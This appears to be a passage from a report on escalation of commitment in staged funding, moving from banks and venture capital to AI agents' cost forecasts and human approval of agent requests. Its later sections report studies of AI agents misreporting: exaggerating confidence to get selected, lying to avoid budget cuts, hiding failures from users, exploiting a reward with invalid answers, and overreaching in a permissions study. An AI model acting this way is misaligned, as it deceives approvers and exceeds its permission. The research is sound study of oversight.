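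A project may continue even after the requester stops asking for money. In 2024 the Army stopped developing a scout helicopter that was due to use a new engine, and the president's budget for fiscal year 2026 contained no money for the engine. Programme officials told GAO that without further funding the engine's manufacturer would have stopped work in 2026. Congress, the approver, kept the work going by providing $175 million. It may have been right to do so, because the Army still plans to put the engine in two other helicopters.

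## Venture capital rounds and bank loans

A single project like Sentinel can show how an approval came about, but not how often approvers continue for too long. Researchers can study that in venture capital firms and banks, which make thousands of staged decisions, by comparing many of those decisions with their results. A venture capital firm usually buys shares in a young company over several funding rounds, so each round is an instalment. A bank makes a similar decision when a borrower in trouble asks for another loan or easier terms.

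### Later rounds, lower returns

In *Throwing good money after bad?* (2007), Isin Guler studied how venture capital firms decide whether to keep funding a company. According to Rita McGrath, a management researcher, the main result was that firms became less likely to end an investment for poor performance as the rounds went on, even though expected returns fell. Guler suggested several reasons, including political agendas, a wish to look good to colleagues, reluctance to admit defeat and too much weight on sunk costs.

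Only the last of these is a sunk-cost effect. A partner might, for example, vote to fund a colleague's struggling company to win that colleague's support later.

Guler's pattern is harder to excuse than the late approvals in the first section's invented project, where the cost to complete fell with each instalment and later payments therefore brought a better return. The venture firms' returns fell in later rounds, even though a company that reaches its fourth round has survived three reviews and ought to be better than average. But older companies are usually less risky, so investors may sensibly accept a lower return. The next round would be a mistake if the expected return fell from 10 percent to a loss, but not if it fell from 30 to 15 percent.

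Data on venture investments also suggest that waiting eventually stops helping. In *IPOs, trade sales and liquidations*, Giot and Schwienbacher analysed more than 20,000 investment rounds in about 6,000 American companies. A company's chance of listing on the stock market rose at first, levelled off and then declined. The timing varied by industry. Biotech and internet companies were the quickest to list, but among failing companies, internet companies closed the quickest and biotech companies the slowest. A deadline that suits an internet company could therefore be too early for a biotech company.

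Venture firms also differ in how they handle failure. Guler (2007), in *An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options*, found that a firm's industry experience, its record of stock market listings and its distance from the company helped explain how it treated unsuccessful companies, but not successful ones. Guler suggests that all investors can recognise progress, whereas signs of failure are ambiguous. In a later study, *Pulling the Plug* (2018), firms that were better at ending failing investments performed better overall, and skill in managing successful ones did not explain the differences in performance. The cause could partly run the other way, because a firm with many promising companies to choose from finds it easier to drop a bad one.

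Parry notes that economic models of venture contracts commonly predict that investors will stop funding companies too early rather than too late. In Parry's own model, moving 5 percent of British venture funding from early to late rounds, without increasing total spending, raises the number of stock market listings by 15 percent. This result comes from a simulation of the market as a whole, so some venture firms could still be keeping bad companies alive while good ones elsewhere run out of money.

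### When no outsider will invest

In venture capital, a rough test for telling these cases apart is whether any new investor wants to join the next round. Rhodes-Kropf (2015), in *Inside Rounds and VC Returns*, found that when only existing investors took part, the company was more likely to fail and less likely to go public, and investors got back less per dollar invested.

An outsider's decision is informative because the price of the shares can adjust. Suppose a company needs $5 million to survive and will then be worth $6 million. A new investor who receives five-sixths of the shares breaks even, so a slightly lower share price would make the deal profitable. If the company will be worth only $4 million, no price is low enough, because the investor would lose $1 million even after taking every share. Neither calculation depends on how much was invested before.

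The test can still be wrong. Existing investors may know something good about the company that they cannot prove to outsiders, or they may refuse to give up so many shares. Companies that fail to attract outsiders are also probably weaker to begin with, so their poor results do not show that the average inside round lost money.

### An option that never expires

Venture firms and companies often justify staged spending by comparing it to a financial option, which gives an investor the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Adner and Levinthal explain why the comparison is misleading. A financial option has a market price, the investor can do nothing to raise its value, and it usually expires on a set date. A development project has no market price and often no end date, and a team is working to make it more valuable. Somebody has to decide to stop the project, whereas an option lapses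 if nobody acts.

Leaving a project's end date open raises its calculated value, because the standard valuation methods assign more value to an option the longer it lasts. A team can therefore raise that value by asking for more time, even if it has achieved nothing.

The decision also looks different to executives and project managers. An executive with a dozen projects can drop one without much trouble. The manager of that project may damage their career by ending it, and often doesn't know what else the company could do with the money. Adner and Levinthal describe this as the difference between "holding the option" and "being the option". At one high-technology firm, managers used the name "death row" for projects that the company had formally recognised as needing to end but kept allowing to continue.

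Sometimes it is right to spare a project from cancellation because it is far enough along to be worth finishing. *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes* (Adner, 2007) describes "rational escalation", which can arise when a company's later decisions do not match the reasoning behind its first one.

### New executives and old loans

A bank usually recognizes a bad loan in two steps. It first makes a provision, setting aside part of its profit for the expected loss, and later writes off what it cannot recover. A lender who wants to postpone both can give the borrower a new loan to keep up the payments on the old one, a practice called evergreening.

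If people keep supporting bad loans because they approved them, as Staw's 1976 exercise would suggest, new managers should be quicker to admit the losses. Staw, Barsade and Koput tested this in *Escalation at the credit window* (1997), using nine years of data from 132 California banks. Turnover among senior executives predicted both provisions for loan losses and write-offs, but neither predicted turnover, which makes it less likely that the banks were replacing executives because of bad results.

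That check was necessary because bankers can lose their jobs over bad loans. Gao, Kleiner and Pacelli (2017), in *Credit and Punishment*, followed nearly 1,500 bankers who arranged large corporate loans between 1994 and 2014. Bankers were more likely to leave after a borrower defaulted, went bankrupt or suffered a downgrade.

But higher provisions do not prove that the new executives judged the loans better. A newcomer can report large losses straight away, let the predecessor take the blame and look good when results improve from the lower starting point. Sarkar's *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* studied Indian banks where chief executives retire at a fixed age, so poor performance could not have caused their departure. Incoming chief executives increased provisions and reduced lending, and the banks' share prices then fell. Earlier evergreening could not explain these results. Some of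 what looks like a recovery from escalation may therefore be a new executive's caution.

### A natural test in India

The same retirement rule provides the most informative test of a new approver. Tantri (2024), in *The Role of Bank CEOs In Zombie Lending During A Crisis*, examined India's 27 government-controlled banks during the global financial crisis. Eleven of them changed chief executive in that period because the previous one had reached the retirement age of 60. The loans studied were among the largest in the country, and the chief executive usually gives final approval for loans of that size.

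In August 2008, India's central bank let banks ease the terms of troubled loans without making the usual provisions. The policy was meant for sound companies that were short of cash, but banks did not have to show that a company was sound. Tantri classed a borrower as weak if its earnings had not covered its interest payments in the year before the crisis.

In any quarter, banks with a new chief executive were 1.1 percentage points less likely to lend to a weak borrower, a reduction of 28.9 percent, which implies a usual rate of about 3.8 percent. They were also 29.6 percent less likely to ease the terms of a weak borrower's existing loans. The fall in lending was 2.38 points when measured against lending to healthier companies. If the two estimates are comparable, the new chief executives also lent relatively more to healthier companies, so they were not simply more cautious with all borrowers.

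Two findings count against the possibility that the chief executives who stayed knew their weak borrowers would recover. The central bank later sent in auditors, and the gap between the provisions they required and those the banks had made was larger at banks that had kept their chief executive through the crisis. Companies that borrowed from banks with new chief executives also increased their investment more.

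Tantri explains this more by chief executives' careers than by their pride. Suppose a bank has lent 100 to an insolvent company and can recover 30 now or 20 in three years. A chief executive who retires in two years can keep the loss off their record by easing the terms. A successor who will still be there in three years must report a loss of 70 now or 80 later, so is better off reporting it now. In practice, good accounts helped the retiring chief executives find their next positions.

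The data also fit this explanation's predictions about when a new approver won't help. In normal times, old and new chief executives treated weak borrowers alike. The same was true during the crisis at banks that were short of capital. Admitting the losses could have threatened those banks, so a new chief executive had the same reason to wait as the old one.

Norden, Van Doornik and Wang (2022), in *Labor Turnover and Bank Risk*, used monthly employment records from Brazil for 2003–2019. They found that banks with higher staff turnover had smaller reserves against loan losses, faster loan growth and lower profits. This is the opposite of what the California study found for senior executives, perhaps because a bank that keeps losing employees also loses what they know about its borrowers.

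### Avoiding the review

McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) found in *Banking on commitment* that escalation in commercial lending fell when banks monitored risky loans more closely and when they moved those loans to a different decision-maker. But some lenders responded to the prospect of intervention by resisting a downgrade of the borrower's risk rating and escalating their commitment to that borrower.

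An evaluation can easily miss this side effect if it looks only at downgraded loans. Suppose 100 borrowers deteriorate and lenders downgrade 70 of them. Closer monitoring may improve decisions about all 70, and the evaluation would then show a success. It would leave out the other 30, who still have their old ratings and whose lenders now have an extra reason not to downgrade them.

The Nunn–McCurdy Act has a similar weakness because managers can rearrange an order to stay below its limits. In both cases, the person who would face the review helps produce the number that triggers it. A bank could instead use a trigger that the lender does not control, such as a missed payment or a fall in the borrower's audited earnings below its interest bill. This would not catch every case, because a lender can prevent a missed payment by making a new loan.

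### Someone new, or a rule made earlier

The bank evidence supports changing the approver more strongly than the laboratory studies did. The benefit seems greatest when the new approver can admit a loss without being blamed for it and will still be in the job if they postpone admitting it. An organisation can arrange both by recording past losses separately and by not giving a troubled project to someone who is about to leave.

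Someone new to a project can still be influenced by their past decisions on other projects. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) reports two experiments with 302 innovation managers. Having wrongly continued a failing project made managers expect more regret from doing so again, which reduced escalation among those less concerned with avoiding losses. Having wrongly dropped a promising project had the opposite effect on managers strongly focused on gains. An organisation that wants a sceptical approver should therefore consider which of these mistakes a candidate made most recently.

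Nickel and colleagues also report a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues in which 208 participants escalated most for goals they had set themselves, less for goals assigned to them and least for goals they had inherited. If this holds outside the laboratory, a new approver who sets their own targets for a project may lose some of the detachment that made changing approvers worthwhile.

The case for setting stopping conditions in advance depends more on argument than on evidence. Adner and Levinthal recommend milestones, strict deadlines and a narrow choice of market, and expect companies that use such limits to drop more projects, and sooner. *Pulling the Plug* links readiness to stop with better performance, but does not establish that rules set in advance were the reason. Adner and Levinthal also doubt that a whole company can commit itself to ignoring good news. A company can more easily restrict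 one team's options, with someone above the team to enforce the limit.

Whether a strict deadline is worthwhile depends on how often late projects succeed. Suppose a late team needs another 20 to finish something worth 100. Continuing is profitable on average only if more than one in five such teams succeeds. Stopping ten of them saves 200, but it gives up 100 if one would have succeeded and 300 if three would have. A company that stops every late project won't learn how often they succeed, so it may be worth letting a few continue and recording the results.

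A venture firm could combine the two remedies by deciding at the start that it will fund a third round only if a new investor joins on the same terms. The condition is hard to dispute later, and the new investor is risking their own money. But when money is scarce, outsiders turn down good companies too, so a firm that follows the rule will abandon some that deserved another round.

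## AI agents forecasting what their own work will cost

The approver of an AI unit's work may have little to go on except the unit's own forecast, whereas an investor in a start-up can check its prospects by seeing whether an outsider will join the next funding round. In the first section's invented project, the whole loss came from forecasts that were half the true cost, so it matters whether AI agents also forecast too low.

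Much of an agent's cost is computing, which suppliers usually bill by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. An agent uses input tokens when it reads and output tokens when it writes. Several studies from 2026 compare agents' forecasts of this cost with their actual use.

### Twenty pairings that erred in the same direction

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models: GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Each worked in four environments: Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets; questions that take several searches to answer; real software bugs; and a simulated warehouse in which the agent uses up money, time and storage space over 24 weeks.

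The researchers first let each agent attempt a task and recorded how much budget each step used. They then replayed the record to the same model. After each step, they paused to tell the model how much it had used and ask it either to estimate a range for the budget still needed or to declare the task impossible. They knew how the run had ended, so they could score every answer. Each pairing of a model and an environment produced roughly 2,000 to 3,000 estimates.

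In all 20 pairings, the models underestimated the remaining budget more often than they overestimated it, both early and late in the run. A forecast that is too low can lead an approver into a loss, but the number of low forecasts doesn't show the size of the shortfall, which determines how much the approver can lose. The forecast ranges were also unreliable. In successful runs on the software bugs, Qwen3's ranges contained the true figure 6.5 percent of the time, the lowest share of any model, and GPT-5.2's did so 44.3 percent of the time, the highest. Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at estimating.

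In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when an approver could have saved little of the budget by stopping it.

Even so, some warnings came early enough to be useful. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each run had ended the first time the model called the task impossible. This rule would have saved between 28 percent (Opus) and 64 percent (GPT-5.2) of the tokens used in failed runs, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Across the five models, it would have stopped 550 of 1,094 failed runs.

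Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much a success is worth. If 100 runs cost $10 each and 40 fail, halving the money spent on failures saves $200. If the rule also ends three runs that would have succeeded, it is worthwhile only if each success is worth less than about $67.

These tasks were far smaller than any project in the earlier sections. The puzzle had a limit of 2,500 tokens, and most models answered the search questions in two to four turns. The models made their estimates from replayed runs, not while working, and no approver acted on them. Newer models may do better, since the weaker models in the study were more optimistic.

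### Too low for tokens, too high for time

In a larger study of software work, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to predict their token use on 500 real programming problems. The agents could inspect the code and run commands before answering. Here too, all eight tended to underestimate, and the highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39.

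Agents may underestimate their costs partly because they normally reread the whole history of their work at every step, which makes cost grow faster than the number of steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, an agent reads 210,000 tokens in twenty steps and 820,000 in forty. An agent that expects twice as many steps to cost twice as much will forecast far too little. This explanation is consistent with Bai and colleagues' finding that the underestimates were largest for input tokens.

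Chance also makes the cost hard to predict. When the same model attempted the same problem four times, the most expensive run typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases thirty times as much. A few very expensive runs raise the average, so an accurate forecast for a typical run will be below the average cost. An approver who funds many runs therefore needs a forecast of the average.

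Using more tokens was not a reliable sign of progress either. Models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems they all failed than on the 230 they all solved. The gap was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about two million for Kimi K2. In runs with high token use, agents often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly.

Models usually overestimate how long their work will take. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three models to forecast how long they would take on each of 222 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were too high for 83 percent of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's for 66 percent and Claude Fable 5.1's for 63 percent. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) found that GPT-5 typically forecast about six times the actual duration, although two small open models tended to guess too low.

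GPT-5 overestimated its time in Garikaparthi's study but underestimated its tokens in the study by Bai and colleagues, so the newer models in *AgentTime* cannot fully explain these opposite errors. Garikaparthi suggests that models have learned from text how long people take over a task but have no information about their own speed. An approver therefore needs to know whether a forecast is in tokens or hours before correcting it.

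Forecasts can also be too high, which may lead an approver to turn down worthwhile work or grant time the agent doesn't need. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents how long to work, Astra kept to the time well, but in 14 of 158 reviewed runs it appeared to finish and then explicitly slept. Allowing about sixteen times as long left the score unchanged on nearly two-thirds of tasks.

### Budgets that ran out

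An agent can also use too much of its budget on one task and leave too little for the rest. In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave each model six problems and a single budget to divide among them. They then used the model's earlier attempts at each problem alone to work out the best division. That division did better than the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons and equally well in the other.

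When the model had a fifth of the budget it would normally use, the most common reason it missed a problem it could have solved was that it had spent the budget on other problems. With four-fifths, it more often stopped after partial progress. The comparison is demanding because the best division of the budget relied on information the models did not have when they started. But it identifies a risk of giving an AI unit one budget for several projects. The unit can move money from a good project to a failing one without making a new request, so the approver gets no chance to refuse.

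The models in *R³-Bench* had answers to submit for some problems, but some agents in *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) used up their budget without delivering anything. The agents had 5 million tokens and ten hours to find a cheap way of processing millions of items, such as product listings. Of 60 runs, 21 reached the token limit, and eight of those had not produced the required file. The agents could check their remaining budget at any time and had been told that the run would end at the limit. In one run, a summary of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning mentioned "keeping an eye on the budget", but Sol then started a script that soon used up what was left.

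The researchers repeated the 21 runs without the cut-off, which is roughly what happens when an approver grants an extension. Some results improved greatly. Opus 5's average score for detecting AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But Sol's score for judging whether products matched a shopper's search was still only about half what it got by answering items one at a time. An agent running out of money is therefore poor evidence about whether more would help.

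Many overruns happen without any request. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed overruns from public reports about 21 software projects for building agents. The worst cost one user about $2,150. In a wider set of 110 reports, which includes requests for missing budget features, the most common causes were software that kept repeating a failed call (27) and costs that users could not easily see (22). Another 12 involved systems with no spending limit. Two raters agreed only moderately on these causes. Because Khan looked specifically for failures, the collection cannot show how common they are.

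Most of these cases look like software faults rather than escalation of commitment, because nobody considered the bad news and decided to continue. A firm spending limit would have stopped the loop and forced someone to decide whether to continue, and only then would the approver's habits matter.

### Whether agents ask for more

No published test or workplace report from 2026 appears to cover AI agents requesting more money, computing power or time in successive steps from an approver who can refuse. The closest test, described in an undated post by Ramp Labs, the research group of a corporate-card company, gave agents a running count of their spending and a tool for requesting a larger budget. The agents never used the tool in more than 5,000 turns. Grading them on how few tokens they used did not visibly change their behaviour.

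Ramp Labs suggests that training has never rewarded models for being frugal. Its result is evidence that agents don't always seek more money when they can. But an agent with enough money has no reason to ask for more, so a stronger test would make the first allowance too small to finish the task.

Developers may also design agents to ask for more resources. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes that an agent near the end of its budget should simplify its approach, accept lower quality or negotiate for more resources. An agent that negotiates for more would be making the kind of request described in earlier sections, at the point when it can cite the most past spending.

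Researchers could test how AI agents request more money by adapting an existing experiment. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) varies separately whether a coding agent has a spending limit and whether its instructions mention the limit. Some agents receive an irrelevant sentence in place of the one about the limit, because any added text might change what an agent does. Researchers could add a tool for requesting more money and record the cost forecast that comes with each request, to see whether agents ask and whether their forecasts become more accurate as the work proceeds.

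### Error, reward or intent

An AI agent may forecast too low because it makes an honest error, because it was rewarded for getting approval or finishing, or because it is trying to mislead. The evidence is strongest for error. In the replays by Lin and colleagues, all five models gave low forecasts even though they gained nothing by doing so.

An experiment with paid work supports the same conclusion. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine small programming jobs, with $1 for each success and a $1 penalty for each failure. The researchers chose jobs that the model had an even chance of being able to do. Every model overestimated its chances. The models chose roughly sensibly given their own estimates, so their overconfidence reduced their earnings. A model that was exaggerating to get work should have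 declined the jobs it expected to fail. Some models learned to accept fewer jobs after failures, but all remained overconfident. On longer software tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

An agent that overestimates its chance of success can greatly underestimate its costs. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that Gemini, asked after doing the work, estimated its success rate at 77 percent when the actual rate was 22 percent. Suppose an agent repeats a task until it succeeds, with the same chance each time. At a 77 percent success rate it would need 1.3 attempts on average, but at 22 percent it would need 4.5. A forecast based on the higher rate would be less than a third of the true average cost, even if the cost per attempt were known exactly.

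Rewards can also distort what agents report, although the best evidence is about confidence rather than cost. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents rate how likely their contributions were to be useful. When a higher rating could get an agent's contribution selected, the average rating rose by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the agents that could get themselves selected by exaggerating, 95.8 percent did so. Adding a penalty for inaccurate ratings cut the rise to 0.070, but 51.6 percent still exaggerated enough to be selected.

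The penalty works poorly near a cutoff because a small exaggeration brings only a small penalty but can gain the agent the full benefit of being selected. If the penalty is the square of the exaggeration, overstating by 0.1 brings a penalty of 0.01 and overstating by 0.2 brings a penalty of 0.04. An agent that gains 0.05 from being selected will find either worthwhile. Likewise, if a project is worth 100 and the agent honestly expects it to cost 105, lowering the forecast to 99 gets the budget request approved instead of refused.

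Zhou and colleagues tested rules that also cancelled the benefit of being selected. These rules almost eliminated the exaggeration when agents had a tool that calculated their expected payoffs. But they rely on random checks of every contribution, including those that weren't selected. Such checks would be difficult for cost forecasts, because nobody learns the true cost of a project that the approver refused.

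Training may also reward low forecasts if developers reward agents for finishing tasks and never check their cost forecasts. No study in this report compares the cost forecasts of otherwise similar agents trained with and without such a reward. Lin and colleagues show that a badly designed reward can ruin forecasts. When they trained a small model by trial and error without first showing it good examples, it either called every task impossible or exploited the reward by giving answers in an invalid format.

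There is some evidence that models deliberately misreport their results. *Write-up of a recent research sprint looking at factors influencing strategic deception* describes a test in which models could exaggerate their performance before a decision about their budget. GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 lied more often as the sum at stake grew, and were more willing to lie to avoid a cut than to obtain an increase. An AI agent whose project faces cancellation is in a similar position. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that met an obstacle, hid their failure from the user and did something else without reporting it. An approver who receives such a report will underestimate the remaining work.

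In *Language-Action Decoupling* (2026), where a manager model divided capital among trader models that reported to it, the researchers found lies in only three of the rounds they reviewed. None of these studies found an agent knowingly understating its forecast costs to win an instalment.

An approver could separate error from the effect of the incentive by asking the agent for two forecasts based on the same record of work, one when nothing depends on the answer and one when approval does. If the two forecasts are 80 and 65 and the true cost turns out to be 100, error accounts for 20 of the second forecast's shortfall and the incentive for the other 15. The comparison would show whether changing the incentive is likely to help, but not whether the extra 15 was deliberate or a habit from training.

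### Forty projects that each lose half a million

The errors of AI units may also be more alike than those of human contractors, since an organisation can run many copies of the same model. In an invented example, forty AI units each run a project worth $1 million when finished. Each project costs $1.5 million, in five equal instalments, but the unit first forecasts $0.9 million, which is 60 percent of the cost. At every later request, it forecasts 60 percent of the true remaining cost. The table shows totals for all forty projects, together worth $40 million when finished.

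| Request | Spent so far, $ million | True cost to complete, $ million | Forecast cost to complete, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 36 |
| 2 | 12 | 48 | 28.8 |
| 3 | 24 | 36 | 21.6 |
| 4 | 36 | 24 | 14.4 |
| 5 | 48 | 12 | 7.2 |

The approver pays $60 million for results worth $40 million, a loss of $20 million. Every approval was right on the figures shown, because the forecast cost to complete was always below the value. All forty units delivered the promised results. An organisation that counts finished projects would record forty successes, and no single loss exceeds half a million dollars.

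If the approver discovers the true costs at the second request, stopping everything limits the loss to $12 million. By the third request, stopping would lose more than continuing, because another $36 million buys results worth $40 million.

The approver can cut the total loss from $20 million to $0.5 million by letting one unit finish before the other thirty-nine start. The approver loses $0.5 million on the first project and learns that its true cost was five-thirds of the forecast. Applying the same correction to the next forecast of $0.9 million gives $1.5 million, so the approver refuses all the others.

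This works so well only because the forty units share the same error. Their similarity makes a bad forecast more expensive when they all start together, but it also makes one finished project a better guide to the rest. An approver would still want to see several projects finish, because the cost of agents' work varies a lot by chance. Letting five finish first would still limit the loss to $2.5 million.

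### Why software projects may be easier to stop

The forty projects were worth nothing until they were finished, but software often has some value earlier. Suppose each instalment delivers usable work worth $0.1 million per project, and completion adds the other $0.5 million. By the third request, the forty projects have delivered $8 million, so finishing them would cost $36 million and add only $32 million, which is no longer worthwhile. An approver who learns the true cost at that point can stop with a loss of $16 million, compared with $8 million at the second request.

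A run may produce no partial result, as happened in the eight runs that delivered no file. A half-finished program may not run, and a half-completed move from one database to another may leave a company maintaining both. The approver benefits from partial work only if the unit arranges it so that each stage leaves something usable.

Pausing is also much cheaper than it was for the canal or the nuclear plants, because there are no construction workers to dismiss or half-built locks to protect. An organisation can usually save an agent's files and the record of its work, then wait for other projects to finish before deciding whether to continue. The agent may have to reread its history when it resumes. Suppliers charge much less for text they have recently processed, but they store it only for a limited time, so after a long pause the organisation may have to pay the full price for that rereading.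 The pause probably still costs little compared with a whole instalment, unless other people or agents are waiting for the work.

Checking the forecast can also take little compute. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) shows how a lightweight probe can predict how many tokens a new coding task will use. Asking a second model for its own forecast is less promising, because the models tested by Lin and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues all tended to guess low, so two forecasts may agree because they share the same error. Forecasting can also use many tokens. Two older Claude models used more than twice as many tokens on the forecast as on the task, while GPT-5.2 used less than 6 percent as many on the forecast as on the task.

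A second model may be more useful if its job is to find faults. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* found that estimates of success tended to be most accurate when the instructions told the reviewing model to look for bugs, although some overconfidence remained.

Simple arithmetic is another possible check. In the warehouse environment, Lin and colleagues compared the models' estimates with a projection that assumed each remaining step would use as much as the average step so far. For money, the projection was often about as accurate as the models. But every warehouse run had twelve steps, and nobody knows in advance how many steps a difficult bug will take to fix.

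Training can improve the forecasts themselves. Lin and colleagues raised a small model's accuracy at judging whether a Sokoban puzzle was feasible from 25.5 to about 90 percent by showing it examples. Predicting the remaining cost was harder. After further training, the model's predicted ranges contained the true figure only 47 percent of the time. Trained models kept only 17 to 36 percent of their score on a different kind of task. An approver who wants to correct an AI unit's forecasts reliably therefore needs earlier forecasts and final costs from the kind of work the unit is asking to do.

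## People and AI models as approvers of AI requests

A low forecast causes a loss only if an approver accepts it. The approver of an AI unit's request may be a person or another AI model. Most research on either kind of approver uses permission prompts or invented investments, so its results apply only indirectly to real budgets.

### Users who approved what they had not asked for

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an AI agent through a simulated day. Eleven of the agent's 18 attempted actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

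One group decided on every action. In another, a model approved eight of the necessary actions and left the user to decide the other ten, including all seven that overreached. The remaining participants set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Who decided | Participants | Prompts about overreaching actions | Prompts approved | Share of all overreaching actions that ran |
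|---|---|---|---|---|
| User, every action | 34 | 238 | 96 (40.3%) | 40.3% |
| Model first, then user | 44 | 308 | 142 (46.1%) | 46.1% |
| User's own rules | 35 | 199 | 133 (66.8%) | 60.4% |

People who wrote their own rules let the most overreaching actions through. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent made its request. Under the full set of rules, 148 overreaching actions ran. Users approved 133 of them when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

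The approval rates in the table are not fully comparable, because people who chose "never" for a category did not see its prompts, and those who did see them may have been readier to approve. But the last column includes every overreaching action, and it still shows a 20-point gap between the rule-writers and those who decided every action. That gap remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons, but the gap with the model-first group did not. Yan had recruited extra people only for the rule-writing group, but the result was similar without them.

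Fatigue probably doesn't explain the gap, because the rule-writers answered only about 11 prompts each, while the people who decided everything answered 18. Perhaps the rule-writers assumed that their rules had already filtered out anything worrying, but the experiment cannot show why they approved more. Nothing real was at stake, so people may be stricter with their own money and messages.

Choosing "ask" resembles a common decision in staged funding, which is to tell the requester to come back before the next stage. This only postpones the decision, though the approver may feel that they have set a limit. In the experiment, "never" would have blocked both attempts to read private data without stopping any necessary work, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it.

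### Habit and fatigue are not sunk-cost effects

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they respond to permission requests from coding agents, then surveyed 115. They cite a finding that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 93 percent of its permission requests. Most of those requests may deserve approval, so the rate alone does not show carelessness.

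About a third of the practitioners who answered the survey's questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved requests by default. One interviewee had stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a fast tool. A third interviewee, with three hours left before a deadline, read nothing and only tested the result. But 77 percent said they looked more closely when an agent's request involved writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges, though people may overstate their care in a survey.

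An approver may accept a request out of habit, because it looks familiar, or out of fatigue, because twenty others are waiting. Neither depends on how much the project has already cost, as a sunk-cost effect would. An experimenter could separate fatigue from a sunk-cost effect by giving approvers a request for a new project at the end of a long day of prompts. Fatigue should make them more willing to approve it, but a sunk-cost effect should not, since nobody has spent anything on it. The remedies also differ, because sending fewer prompts may help a tired approver but will not weaken someone's attachment to a project or correct a low forecast.

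Approving a file edit also differs from approving spending because it doesn't draw on a budget the approver must track. An agent can often continue its task after being refused a permission, whereas refusing an instalment usually stops a project partway. Somebody who clicks through file permissions may still examine a request for $20,000 closely, so the 93 percent figure is a poor guide to how often people would approve spending. Habit is most likely to affect spending approvals when instalments are so small and frequent that each looks as routine as a file edit.

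### When an AI recommends continuing or did the earlier work

An AI unit may recommend continuing its own project, and an approver may trust that recommendation more or less than a colleague's. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) tested how AI advice affects a different kind of decision. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of any winnings to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human advice, but neither changed how much they chose to give.

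That result may not extend to project funding. People already have views about charity, but an approver may have no idea what it costs to finish a piece of software and may have to rely on the adviser. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which people readily followed a chatbot's personal advice, even when it did not help them.

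To test whether AI advice causes escalation, researchers would need to give everyone the same forecast and vary only who recommends continuing. Otherwise, people might continue because the AI forecast a low cost to complete, not because an AI advised them to. Researchers could add a group whose AI adviser recommends stopping, because a trusted AI could also help people abandon a bad project.

In the card game described earlier, players were less likely to keep paying when the computer had made the earlier payments. People might therefore feel less attached to a project that an AI unit started within its own allowance. But a person who approved each instalment is still responsible for those approvals, even if an AI did all the work. The comparison is also limited because the computer in the game never described its progress or asked anyone to continue.

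### One model in Staw's exercise

Some organisations may use an AI model as the approver. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) ran 6,500 trials of OpenAI's o4-mini, based on Staw's 1976 investment exercise. In the first 2,000, which followed the original closely, the model made or inherited the first choice, received the results and then divided $20 million.

The next table shows how much of the $20 million went to the division that had received the first investment. The last column comes from the 2025 replication with people.

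| First choice | Later results | o4-mini, $ million | People, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Bad | 4.7 | 8.4 |
| Own | Good | 14.4 | 11.5 |
| Inherited | Bad | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Inherited | Good | 14.2 | 9.0 |

Barkett and colleagues contrast the model's behaviour with Staw's original finding that people gave more to their own failing choice. The model looks less unusual compared with the newer human results, in which people also gave less after bad results than after good ones. But the model's difference was about three times as large as people's for its own choices and over four times as large for inherited ones.

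Responsibility for the first choice had opposite effects on people and the model, however. After bad results, people gave $1.4 million more to their own choice than to an inherited one, while the model gave $0.5 million less. The instructions may explain why the model gave less to its own choice. When it had made the first choice, the researchers also warned it that senior managers were watching and that its job depended on sound judgement. They gave it no such warning about its job when it had inherited the choice.

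The results also do not show that the model's larger cuts were better decisions, because Staw's exercise has no correct answer.

In another 2,000 trials, o4-mini's role was closer to an approver's, because it advised an executive who had made the first investment. In the 500 trials where the executive proposed putting more money into a failing division, the model never supported the plan.

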